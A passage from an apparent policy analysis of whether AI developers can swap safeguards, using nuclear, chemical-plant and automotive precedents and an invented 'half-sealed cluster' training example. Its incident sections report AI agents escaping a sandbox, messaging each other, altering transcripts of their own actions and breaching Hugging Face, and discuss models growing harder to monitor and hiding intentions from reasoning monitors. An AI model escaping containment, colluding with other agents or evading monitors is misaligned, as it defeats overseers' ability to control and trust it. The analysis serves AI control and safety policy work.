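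According to its changelog, Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is another way to close a gap. Earlier versions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to guard against. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

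Anthropic argued that these insiders added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. It said the danger from weapons advice came from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. For models that automate research, it said the danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal it. This is a proper argument about risk pathways, but it led to a permanent change in the requirement. An interim measure would have left the company with an acknowledged shortfall to fix. After the revision, the company no longer had a shortfall on this point to compensate for or repair.

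The change took effect the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. That doesn't prove the company would have failed the older standard, and Anthropic recorded the change publicly, which section 6.2 did not require for an interim measure. But if a developer can redefine a requirement when it falls due, it can avoid strict conditions on substitutes. A rule for temporary substitutes therefore needs a second rule, for instance that a developer may not relax a requirement it is currently failing to meet.

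Anthropic's current policy has no section on interim measures. Anthropic reports noteworthy temporary deviations in its Risk Reports, but its promise to try to avoid a significant increase in risk covers only "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes, and the policy does not define how long a change can last and still be temporary. As the policy is written, a temporary substitute has to meet a weaker standard than in 2025, when it had to provide as much assurance as the missing safeguard, although outsiders are now more likely to learn of it.

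### Alternatives under the European code

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that the Act says pose "systemic risk".

The chapter lists specific security measures to protect model weights. A developer may replace many of them with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, for example because its computer systems are organised differently. It must describe its security measures in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office and justify how each alternative achieves the objective of the measure it replaced. For safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, the chapter gives examples such as filtering and training a model to refuse. Choosing one of these over another does not count as a substitution,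 but the developer must still describe its choice and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The code is closer to the customized approach for payment cards than to a repair deadline. A developer can use an alternative permanently and does not need to show that anything prevented it from using the listed measure. The AI Office receives the justification but does not have to approve it before the developer releases the model. These terms suit a company with a better design, but they would not set a date by which the managers of the half-sealed cluster must finish sealing it.

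### Fire patrols that lasted for years

Temporary substitutes can become permanent, as they did at American nuclear plants. After a 1975 fire damaged safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each reactor to keep at least one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown free from fire damage. Where two sets shared an area, the plant could either separate them by 20 feet and install automatic fire detection and suppression, or put a barrier between them. The barrier had to withstand fire for three hours, or for one hour if the area had automatic detection and suppression.

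When a barrier turns out to be faulty, a plant can take an "interim compensatory measure" without prior approval. This is usually a fire watch, in which employees stand guard or patrol the area looking for signs of fire. The NRC describes such measures as short-term protection until the plant completes permanent repairs.

*Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some plants had used fire watches for years. Staff at one reactor had relied on them for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers. Many other watches began after tests in the 1980s and 1990s showed that two widely used materials for protecting cables from heat did not last as long as they should. NRC rules told plants to correct faults promptly but set no time limit. Inspectors also reported that some plants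 relied too heavily on hourly patrols.

GAO visited 10 of the 65 sites, a sample that does not represent the whole industry. A complete count would have been difficult because the NRC had no central database of long-running compensatory measures.

The same report describes plants that, without written approval, relied on workers to operate valves and pumps by hand during a fire instead of protecting the cables that controlled them. Plant officials told GAO that NRC staff had approved some of these actions only verbally, and that plants had adopted others because the NRC had accepted them in similar situations. In 2006 the NRC gave plants until March 2009 to comply. Because rebuilding would take a lot of resources, staff at most of the sites GAO visited planned to do so by applying for exemptions or adopting newer rules based on risk analysis. A deadline therefore forces plants to act, but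 they may respond by making the substitute permanent.

GAO recommended that the NRC limit how long a plant could use a compensatory measure, identify the measures that exceeded the limit, and set deadlines for ending them. The NRC declined, arguing in its April 2009 reply that adequate compensatory measures give comparable protection however long a plant uses them, because they are only one of several layers of defence and inspectors check a sample of them. GAO marked the recommendation "Closed – Not Implemented". The NRC did complete a database of exemptions in December 2009, and it promised to measure its progress on the underlying faults.

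GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) reported that the agency had developed those measures of progress and regarded any compensatory measure older than 18 months as "extended", but still had not adopted the limits. In 2017, two campaign groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Beyond Nuclear, petitioned the NRC for enforceable rules and a maximum duration. They cited the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where inspectors found in 1995 that staff had redefined a "continuous" fire watch as a patrol every 15 to 20 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough* listed a dozen reactors that still met neither the older fire rules nor the newer ones. The NRC rejected the petition in *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* (2020), saying that each plant's licence already requires it to carry out its compensatory measures and that the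 petitioners had presented too little new information.

Some evidence supports the NRC's position. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and the agency judged that all of them had limited safety significance. No fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. *Development of Metric Monitoring Methodologies* (Melly and Hill, 2011), an NRC study, found that significant fires became less frequent between 1985 and 2011, although there was no clear trend in the last ten of those years.

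But this record hardly tests the patrols. Melly and Hill counted 62 significant fires at American plants from 2002 to 2010, about one for every 15 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a reactor with a patrol in place of a seal for five years would have a third of a significant fire on average, and the fire would probably start away from the missing seal. A reactor whose seal was replaced within a month would have 1/180 of a fire on average. The longer delay exposes the plant to 60 times as much risk of a fire that tests the patrol, yet most plants that waited five years would have no such fire.

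The record therefore shows that "temporary" means little without an end date, even in an industry with licences and resident inspectors, although it does not show that the patrols caused harm. AI developers have less outside supervision, so their substitutes could last at least as long, and renewals could become routine, as some waivers did in spaceflight. Training clusters may be replaced or rebuilt sooner than reactors, which might end a substitute early unless engineers copy it into the next cluster. The NRC's argument that duration doesn't matter is also weaker for AI, because more capable models may well be better at evading monitors, whereas fires were no harder for patrols to catch in 2008 than in 1998.

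### A worksheet for the half-sealed cluster

In this invented example, the managers can now make their request on the payment-card form, with two rows added for approval and expiry. The monitoring does nothing against a thief, so the engineers also limit how much data can leave the cluster.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Constraints | The logging and login services need outside connections, and rebuilding them will take three months. The training run has not started and could wait. |
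| 2. Substitute | Improved detectors read the model's reasoning and actions, and staff on duty day and night can stop the run. Outgoing data is limited to 1 gigabyte a day. |
| 3. Objective | Isolation keeps the model in and intruders out. The detectors are meant to stop an escape, and the data limit is meant to stop a thief from copying the weights. |
| 4. Added risk | The model could do damage before staff react. A flaw in the logging service could let the model out and also hide its actions from the detectors. An intruder could tamper with the run. |
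| 5. Validation | Staff stop 150 staged escapes without a miss, some of them through the logging service and some at night. They repeat the test every month on the latest version of the model. |
| 6. Maintenance | The run stops automatically if the detectors or the data limit fail. A named engineer checks both every day. |
| 7. Approval | The head of security decides and does not report to the head of training. The board receives the form before the run starts. |
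| 8. Expiry | Permission ends after 90 days. If the isolation is unfinished, the run pauses. Only the board can grant an extension, once, for up to 30 days. |

On a strict reading, the developer's request fails at the form's first field, the constraint. The retailer with the unpatched server has customers waiting to pay, while the developer has not begun its run and can avoid the risk by starting later. The connections are a real technical constraint on sealing the cluster, but training before it is sealed is a matter of convenience. If having to delay counted as a constraint, any manager with a launch date could claim one. The form suits a fault that engineers discover in a system already in use, when shutting it down would itself do harm.

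If the company decides that the delay would be serious enough to count, the fourth field is the hardest to fill in. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief limited to 1 gigabyte a day could copy less than 5% of them in 90 days, so the limit is a plausible substitute against that kind of theft. It would do little to stop the model from attacking another computer, which may take only a few kilobytes. The detectors have to prevent such an attack, and the head of security should refuse permission if the same flaw in the logging service could both let the model out and disable the detectors. Nobody has offered a substitute for keeping out an intruder who wants to tamper with the run, so that part of the shortfall remains.

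The entry on expiry matters most if the engineers are late. By day 90, the managers will have a partly trained model, will have spent most of the budget, and will have seen nothing go wrong for three months. Stopping will be harder for them than delaying the start would have been. The company should therefore program the pause before training begins and give the managers no way to cancel it.

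## Do safeguards fail independently enough to replace one another?

In arguing that monitoring could replace isolation in the half-sealed cluster, the managers assumed that the two fail independently. Every claim that layered safeguards are equivalent depends on a similar assumption. If one weakness can defeat both layers, as a flaw in the logging service might, the developer has less protection than it calculated, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

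### How a shared cause changes the result

Take two layers that each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Engineers allow for common-cause failure with a simple model that divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share *b* comes from causes that defeat both layers at once, such as a power cut, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that layer. If *p* is each layer's chance of failing, the chance that both fail is about

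(1 − *b*)²*p*² + *bp*

The first term is the chance that the two layers fail at the same time for separate reasons. The second is the chance that a shared cause defeats both. When *b* is 10%, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001, so both layers fail about 1 time in 925, nearly eleven times as often as if they were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail | Compared with independent layers |
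|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | the same |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 2 times as often |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 11 times as often |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 50 times as often |

Adding more layers may not help much. A third layer of the same quality would cut the chance of total failure to 1 in a million if all three failed independently. If the shared cause defeats the third layer too, adding it cuts the chance only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 999.

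Shared flaws can undermine a claim that two arrangements are equally safe, as the half-sealed cluster shows. In the original figures, the required and proposed arrangements each allowed 0.2 incidents a year. If one in ten of the flaws that let the model out also disables the detectors, closer monitoring misses that 10% of escapes and 1 in 50 of the rest, or 11.8% in total. The proposed arrangement then allows 1.18 incidents a year. The required arrangement's figure rises only to 0.28, because it depends much less on the detectors. The managers' substitute therefore allows more than four times as many incidents as the control it replaces.

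### How process engineers count layers

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries often use *layer of protection analysis* to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. For each scenario, they estimate how often the triggering event occurs, then multiply that by the probability that each safeguard qualifying as an independent protection layer fails.

To qualify, a safeguard must be able to stop the scenario by itself, regardless of what started it or whether the other layers have failed. The plant must also be able to check the safeguard's performance through tests or records. Training, procedures and warning signs usually do not qualify on their own.

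Analysts generally give credit in factors of ten, and only to layers that fail no more than 1 time in 10. An operator's response to an alarm typically gets a factor of 10, if there is enough time to act. A well-maintained relief valve might get a factor of 100. Automatic shutdown systems can get more, depending on their design and testing.

Suppose the controller that keeps a fuel tank from overfilling fails once every ten years. An operator who hears a high-level alarm fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years. If the alarm and the shut-off share a sensor, the analyst counts them as one safeguard. Counting only the shut-off, the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years. If both rely on the controller's own gauge, and a fault in that gauge caused the controller to fail,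 the analyst counts neither, and the estimate becomes one overflow every ten years.

Safeguards that depend on the same person also count as one. For example, if two alarms alert the same operator, that operator may miss both when away or overwhelmed.

A tank overflowed in this way at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005. Its level gauge stuck, so the alarms that relied on it did not sound. A separate switch should still have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock that kept it in its working position. The petrol vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The switch was designed to be independent of the gauge, but it failed too because nobody had checked that it worked.

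In the half-sealed cluster case, this method gives ordinary monitoring no credit because it misses 1 attempt in 5. The required arrangement therefore relies on isolation alone and allows one incident a year. Closer monitoring depends on staff responding to an alert, so a cautious analyst would credit it with a factor of ten, even if tests suggested fifty. The proposed arrangement then also allows one incident a year. But if the detectors get their data through the logging service, and that service is also the escape route, the method gives them no credit for escapes through it. If every escape used that route, the proposed arrangement would allow ten incidents a year.

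AI developers could adopt this way of counting, but their numbers would be less reliable than those for plants, which have long records of how often valves and gauges fail. Unlike a valve, a capable model may also search for weaknesses in the other safeguards, trying many routes and returning to one that works. Its attempts are then not random draws with a fixed chance of success, and layers that seem independent in ordinary use may fail together because the model has found a weakness they share.

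### Two weaker requirements in place of a strict one

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, lets engineers replace one strict safety requirement with two weaker ones. It grades requirements from A to D by how dangerous a malfunction would be, and stricter grades require more rigorous design and testing. Engineers may meet a grade D requirement with two elements, for instance both at grade B, or one at C and one at A. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

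To show that two elements are independent, engineers look for shared causes of failure and for cascades, in which one element's failure makes the other fail. Two copies of the same software in a car are generally not independent enough, because both contain the same mistakes. After combining the two elements, engineers must still test the result to the original, stricter grade.

A car's powered sliding door must not open while the car is moving fast. The door controller can keep it shut, and a separate switch can cut power to the motor. If both get the car's speed from the same sensor, a false reading of zero defeats both. The engineers can relax the requirements on the controller and the switch, but the speed sensor still has to meet the full requirements.

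The rule suggests that AI developers should be wary of using a model to monitor another copy of itself, since the two may overlook the same things. Under the rule, a developer that cannot remove a shared component can instead hold it to the standard of the control it helps to replace. In the half-sealed cluster, the logging service would have to be as secure as complete isolation, but the managers want to start training before the engineers have made it that secure.

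### The safeguards that were missing in July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face shows how several safeguards can be absent for one reason. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that, to measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous cyber work.

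OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test also ran without the standing instructions that tell the company's products to stay within bounds, and without the reviewer model that checks risky actions. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It relied on the sandbox to contain the models, although general security monitoring was also running.

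OpenAI's safeguards included filters, instructions, a reviewer, reasoning monitors and a sandbox. Of these, only the sandbox was working during this test, because the company had not extended its other protections to all internal evaluations. An equivalence claim therefore has to count only the controls that operate during the activity it covers.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) got past it through previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The agents could also exchange messages through the service. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but both barriers depended on the same service.

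Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents achieved some things that an agent working alone could not have. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's account or its planned fixes.

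So the *attempts* were not independent either. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is a little under 10%, whether or not they communicate. If they cannot communicate, an agent that gets out will probably be alone. If it can share its method, dozens of others may follow, and the harm per failure could be far larger than the developer assumed.

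The people who responded to alerts were another layer of protection, which failed in June. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff said they did not need to stop it. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not grasp the messages' significance. After partial repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

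OpenAI later tested some of the missing protections. With the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT, the rate at which models compromised outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewer model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. These preliminary results suggest that both controls are useful, but they don't justify multiplying their effects, because the few agents that ignore clear instructions may also be the best at getting past a reviewer.

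After the breach, OpenAI decided not to rely on sandboxing alone. Its technical report calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit each kind of attack. OpenAI's separate network barriers around the sandbox and the whole cluster follow this principle. The report also calls for "additional compensating controls" against attacks on the security systems themselves. OpenAI presents these as extra layers, not as a reason to leave out another control.

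### What a replay can show

OpenAI extended its monitoring after the breach and tested it on recordings of the agents' behaviour. In this replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

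The result shows that the detectors can quickly recognise this behaviour. It also supports OpenAI's view that the absence of reasoning monitors mattered. If the new system had missed the recorded attack, that would have been strong evidence against using it in place of isolation.

Passing a replay is weaker evidence in a monitor's favour. OpenAI knew what the agents had done and had used that knowledge to make its monitors better at finding such behaviour in past records. To estimate how often the monitors would miss something new, OpenAI would need to test them on incidents their designers had not seen. A replay also cannot show how a model would behave if it knew about the monitors and tried to avoid them. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI produced the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published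 an independent validation.

The replay ends with an alert, but a protection layer also needs a response. In June, staff received an alert and let the test continue. Whether they would follow OpenAI's newer rule on pausing after severe alerts depends partly on how many false alarms they get in normal work, which a replay of one real attack does not measure.

The September incident, which Business Today also reports, is better evidence. A live model found an unexpected way onto the internet, and the monitors flagged it in only 15 minutes. An equivalence claim needs this kind of observation because it shows how monitoring performed after isolation had failed.

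But one success is very little evidence about a rate. If the monitors have caught one real escape out of one, their true miss rate could be as high as 95% at the usual confidence level. The record may also be missing escapes that nobody noticed.

The design of the monitoring system complicates the count further. Diario TI describes four stages:

- Cheap probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
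- A reviewer model reads its recent reasoning and actions.
- An investigating agent examines the full history.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares that history with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Four stages may provide fewer than four layers of protection. The reviewer sees everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. Suppose the probes miss 1 dangerous act in 100, and the reviewer misses 1 in 100 of those it sees. If both checked every act and their errors were independent, 1 dangerous act in 10,000 would get past both. In this sequence, an act gets through if the reviewer never receives it or misjudges it, so about 1 in 50 get through.

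This arrangement still makes sense because it saves computing power and spares staff many false alarms. The random sample also helps with long attacks. If OpenAI samples separately for each of 45 suspicious actions that the probes miss, the reviewer has a 90% chance of seeing at least one. But an analyst should treat the sequence as one layer and measure how often it fails as a whole.

The comparison with network logs adds some independence because it gives investigators a source other than the model's transcript, which could matter if the model altered that transcript. In July, agents looked for ways to change the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. A model that altered those logs could mislead both the reviewer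 and the investigating agent.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-team tests among its evaluation methods. These can cover some of what a replay misses, particularly if the testers use attacks that the monitors' designers have not seen.

### When the next model is harder to monitor

A developer that has measured how well a control works on one model may have to measure it again for the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company as saying it takes this decrease in monitorability "very seriously". If later models showed similar declines, OpenAI would probably soon have much less confidence that its current systems could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

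Monitors that read a model's reasoning work best when the model writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over the content of its written reasoning, and is investigating whether future training can reverse this. OpenAI is also studying how to defend against models that can misbehave without writing out a plan, and looking at alternatives that examine a model's internal activity.

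Suppose the managers of the half-sealed cluster have shown that their detectors miss only 1 escape in 50. They then train a more capable model, and the same detectors miss 1 in 10. With partial isolation unchanged, incidents rise from 0.2 to 1 a year, although nobody has weakened or removed a control.

Greater capability can weaken isolation at the same time. If the new model is also twice as likely to get past the network barrier, incidents rise to 2 a year, ten times the original figure. The same improvement can make a model better at both escaping and avoiding detection, which makes it a common cause of failure. Two layers may therefore get worse together on the new model, even if they failed independently in every test on the old one.

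Evidence about alignment can go out of date too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the developer can overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so such tests can help a developer choose the better of two models. But to show that alignment can make up for weaker isolation, the developer has to know how often the model will actually misbehave.

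Improving one layer can also damage another. OpenAI is adding more training that penalises unsafe behaviour, which should make dangerous actions rarer. But experiments by OpenAI researchers in 2025 showed that penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning could teach it to hide them while it continued to cheat. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever its monitors flag, alerts may fall because the model behaves better or because the monitors miss more. The developer should keep some detectors out of training so that it can tell which has happened.

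### Measuring layers together

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes defence in depth as combining safeguards so that others may still prevent harm when one fails. This is a good reason to add a safeguard even when nobody knows exactly how much it helps. To justify removing one, a developer must know how often the remaining safeguards fail in the cases that safeguard would have stopped.

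Most evidence about safeguards comes from studying them separately. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, reviews five practices: filtering training data, further training to make models safer, monitoring, controlling access, and evaluating models before release. It describes how each is currently practiced, the evidence supporting it, and its limitations. Separate findings help a developer improve each safeguard, but they don't establish how likely several are to fail together.

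The review also describes a possible common cause of failure. Developers use pre-release evaluations to help set the conditions of release and design other safeguards. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the developer may allow wide access, use weaker filters and monitor less closely. An inventory of safeguards would still list several layers, even though one mistaken test result had weakened them all.

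Developers can look for shared dependencies without estimating any probabilities by listing the components, data, staff and test results that each control relies on and marking every item that appears more than once. Monitoring, alignment and security, the three principles in Infosecurity Magazine's account of OpenAI's August plans, could all depend on the same evaluation of what a model can do, even though they are different kinds of protection. The list won't reveal unknown shared causes, so finding no repeated items does not prove that the controls fail independently.

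To show with 95% confidence that two layers fail together no more than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic attempts without a joint failure. They could run fewer tests by deliberately disabling the first layer and testing only the second. But if they open a network barrier by hand, for example, they leave out the flaw that would have opened it in a real escape, and that flaw might also have disabled the monitors.

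A red team that finds its own way through the barrier provides better evidence. In exercises like OpenAI's, each successful break-out tests both layers together if the usual monitors are running and their operators have no warning. Suppose the invented developer's monitoring catches all of the first 20 break-outs in such exercises. The true miss rate could still be about 14%. With partial isolation, that would mean 1.4 incidents a year, seven times the original figure for the required arrangement. The managers would need about 150 such break-outs without a miss to support their claim of 1 in 50. The engineers would be repairing the barrier after each one, so most of the evidence would come from flaws that no longer exist.

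## Does permission to substitute weaken discipline inside a developer?

The managers of the half-sealed cluster assume that staff will answer alerts as carefully after the company approves the swap as they did in the tests. But the approval itself might change how staff behave. Suppose they now let through 1 in 20 of the alerts they would once have acted on. The monitoring would then miss almost 7% of escapes instead of 2%, and the proposed arrangement would allow 0.69 incidents a year, more than three times the 0.2 the managers promised. With complete isolation and ordinary monitoring, the same decline in care would raise incidents only from 0.2 to 0.24, because the isolation doesn't depend on how staff respond to alerts.

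### How permission could help or harm

Critics expect substitution to weaken discipline in several ways. Staff who have done good safety work may feel entitled to neglect something else, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. People may begin to treat an obligation as optional so long as they compensate for skipping it. An exception that caused no trouble makes the next one easier to grant. And if teams can use credit from one safeguard to offset a gap in another, they may argue over how much credit they deserve instead of fixing the gap.

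Supporters answer that a ban on substitutes affects behaviour too. For example, an engineer who finds an open connection halfway through a training run may keep quiet about it if the only response the rules allow is to stop a run that costs millions. If the rules allow a temporary substitute, the engineer can report the connection without stopping the run, and somebody has to put their name to the substitute. Supporters also expect people to find ways around a rule when they can't meet it, and otherwise to keep it.

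No public study compares AI teams that may substitute safeguards with teams that may not. The other evidence tends to be weaker in design the closer it is to AI developers. It ranges from randomised experiments on students and online workers, through comparisons of companies and the history of one accident, to statements by people in and around the AI industry.

### Does good conduct excuse a lapse?

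In a typical licensing experiment, psychologists have some people do something good and others do something neutral, then give everyone a chance to behave badly. In one study, people who had been able to buy environmentally friendly products later shared less money with others and stole more.

The average licensing effect was 0.31 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 91 studies with 7,397 participants, and 0.32 in another of 106 studies. With an effect of 0.31, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect.

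These averages are probably too high. The 91 studies had about 81 participants each, while a study needs about 330 to detect an effect of 0.31 four times in five. Results from small studies vary widely, and if journals are more likely to publish those that happen to find a large effect, the pooled average rises.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias. They first fixed some serious errors in the larger dataset. For instance, an effect of 0.52 appeared as 3.2 and 3.5 because the original paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. The remaining 76 independent results had an average effect of 0.27.

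Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections. The first measures how effects shrink as studies become more precise and extrapolates to a study with no sampling error. It gave −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second estimates how much less often studies without a significant result are published and adjusts for the missing ones. It gave 0.18, at which the licensed person would behave worse about 55% of the time. Kuper and Bott warn that the first figure may be too low and the second too high. Results from large replications fall in the same range. Two sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no effect, and a multi-laboratory project with 3,134 participants found an effect of 0.15.

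A more recent analysis suggests that licensing depends on being observed. In a preprint, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which somebody observed the participants with those in which nobody did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 with an observer and −0.01 without one. They calculate that the observed experiments favour licensing over no licensing by about nine to one, and that the unobserved ones favour no licensing by about the same odds. Rotella and colleagues, who had registered this prediction in advance, conclude that licensing works through reputation, because people who have shown others that they are good can lapse in front of them without losing their good standing.

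If that is right, an engineer who privately knows that the monitoring is excellent would not feel entitled to be careless, but a company that has just announced a safety achievement might. Public safety credits would then be riskier for discipline than an internal form that few people read. This extrapolates far from the experiments, which mostly study individuals acting for themselves in brief, low-stakes tasks. A developer's safety decision involves many people, some of whom are paid to object.

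### When the good deed belongs to the employer

Experiments on paid workers come closer to the situation inside a developer, because the employer does the good deed and the misconduct happens on the job. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and introduced a corporate social responsibility programme for some of them. The programme increased the share of workers who shirked their main duties by 24% in relative terms, so if 25 workers in 100 shirked without it, 31 would shirk with it.

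Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to make phone calls and report the results. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could check the reports against the actual calls. Workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported, on average, 0.65 fewer calls out of five than those who had not. Signing an honour code reduced misreporting by a similar amount, 0.54 calls. Neither reduced false claims for bonus payments.

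The two teams may have tested different things. Burbano and Chiles point out that in a 2017 version of List and Momeni's study, the main effect was statistically significant only when the firm said it gave to charity "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". The same message without those words produced no significant effect. Burbano and Chiles had a rival result to defend, and a significant finding under one wording and an insignificant one under another do not prove that the wording mattered. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people use a good deed to excuse their own lapses only if they feel the deed is partly theirs. If so, a developer's general reputation for research would harm discipline less than credits that a team earns itself and can use to offset its own shortfalls.

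*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which workers were randomly divided into six groups. Workers read about the employer's ethics, its social and environmental values, or neither, and half of them were also told that the employer might monitor their work. Messages about values reduced misconduct, and so did the warning about monitoring. But the messages reduced misconduct very little further among workers who also received the warning, apparently because monitoring made them feel less trusted.

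Someone who approves a substitute should therefore not multiply the benefits of a good safety culture by those of close supervision, for much the same reason that they should not multiply the failure probabilities of two linked safeguards. Supervision did reduce misconduct by itself, so the result is not an argument against it. But online workers on short jobs have little in common with salaried engineers, who may have joined a company because of its safety record and may lose their careers if they are caught cutting corners.

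### When a duty acquires a price

Evidence that a price can displace a sense of duty comes from ten day-care centres in Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) recorded how many parents were late over four weeks. Six centres then charged late parents a fine of about $3 for twelve weeks, while the other four changed nothing.

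Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled under the fine. In the published version of the study, Gneezy and Rustichini report that it did not fall when the fine ended. They argue that the contract between parents and centres was incomplete because it did not specify what would happen to parents who came late. Parents might have feared an angry teacher or the loss of their child's place. The fine showed them that the penalty was small, and they remembered this after the fine ended.

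Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, call this explanation "intuitively powerful" and note that other works have cited the study more than 2,000 times. The study had a control group and found a large effect, but it covered only ten centres and tested only one, very low fine. A $300 fine would presumably have led most parents to arrive on time.

For AI developers, the experiment is more relevant to small charges than to large ones. If a developer charged its teams' budgets a few thousand dollars for each open connection, the teams might well leave more connections open, and keep doing so after the charge ended. The $12 million that developer B paid for permits in the earlier example is harder to ignore. The result also depends on people feeling a duty that a price can displace. Engineers may feel such a duty strongly, but the executives who would decide whether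 to buy credits may already think of a delay mainly as a cost.

### Do companies that do good behave worse elsewhere?

Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for licensing by whole companies in *License to Ill*, a study of 49 Fortune 500 firms. Firms that had done more for society tended to treat some of their stakeholders worse afterwards. The link was stronger where the chief executive cared more about appearing moral, which fits the later finding about audiences.

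However, these companies' good works were not randomly assigned. A company that expects a scandal may give generously beforehand to limit the damage, and a prominent company may attract more notice for both its charity and its misconduct. The sample is also small. With 49 companies, even a simple correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so studies of this size tend to exaggerate the links they find.

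Carbon offsets are the closest working parallel to a transferable safety credit. If buying offsets weakened discipline, buyers should cut their own emissions more slowly than other companies. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) compared 89 multinational companies in the oil and gas, car and airline industries and found no significant difference in climate ambition or progress between those that used offsets and those that did not. Ecosystem Marketplace, which publishes data on carbon trading, reported in 2023 that buyers of carbon credits were 1.8 times as likely as other companies to be reducing their emissions from year to year.

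Neither result shows that offsets make companies more careful. Managers who worry about the climate may both buy offsets and cut emissions, which could hide a harmful effect of the offsets. Ecosystem Marketplace also has an interest in the market it covers. The null result is only weak evidence that offsets do no harm. If 89 companies fell into two roughly equal groups, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about one time in three.

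Companies in Stolz and Probst's sample spent very little on offsets compared with their investment budgets, and most voluntary offsets release the buyer from no legal obligation, so these companies had little reason to change their plans because of them. A safety credit that let a developer start a training run three months early could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would tempt managers far more. The carbon evidence therefore counts against the claim that any offset, however small, weakens its buyer's discipline, but it is much weaker evidence about valuable offsets.

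### How exceptions accumulated before *Challenger*

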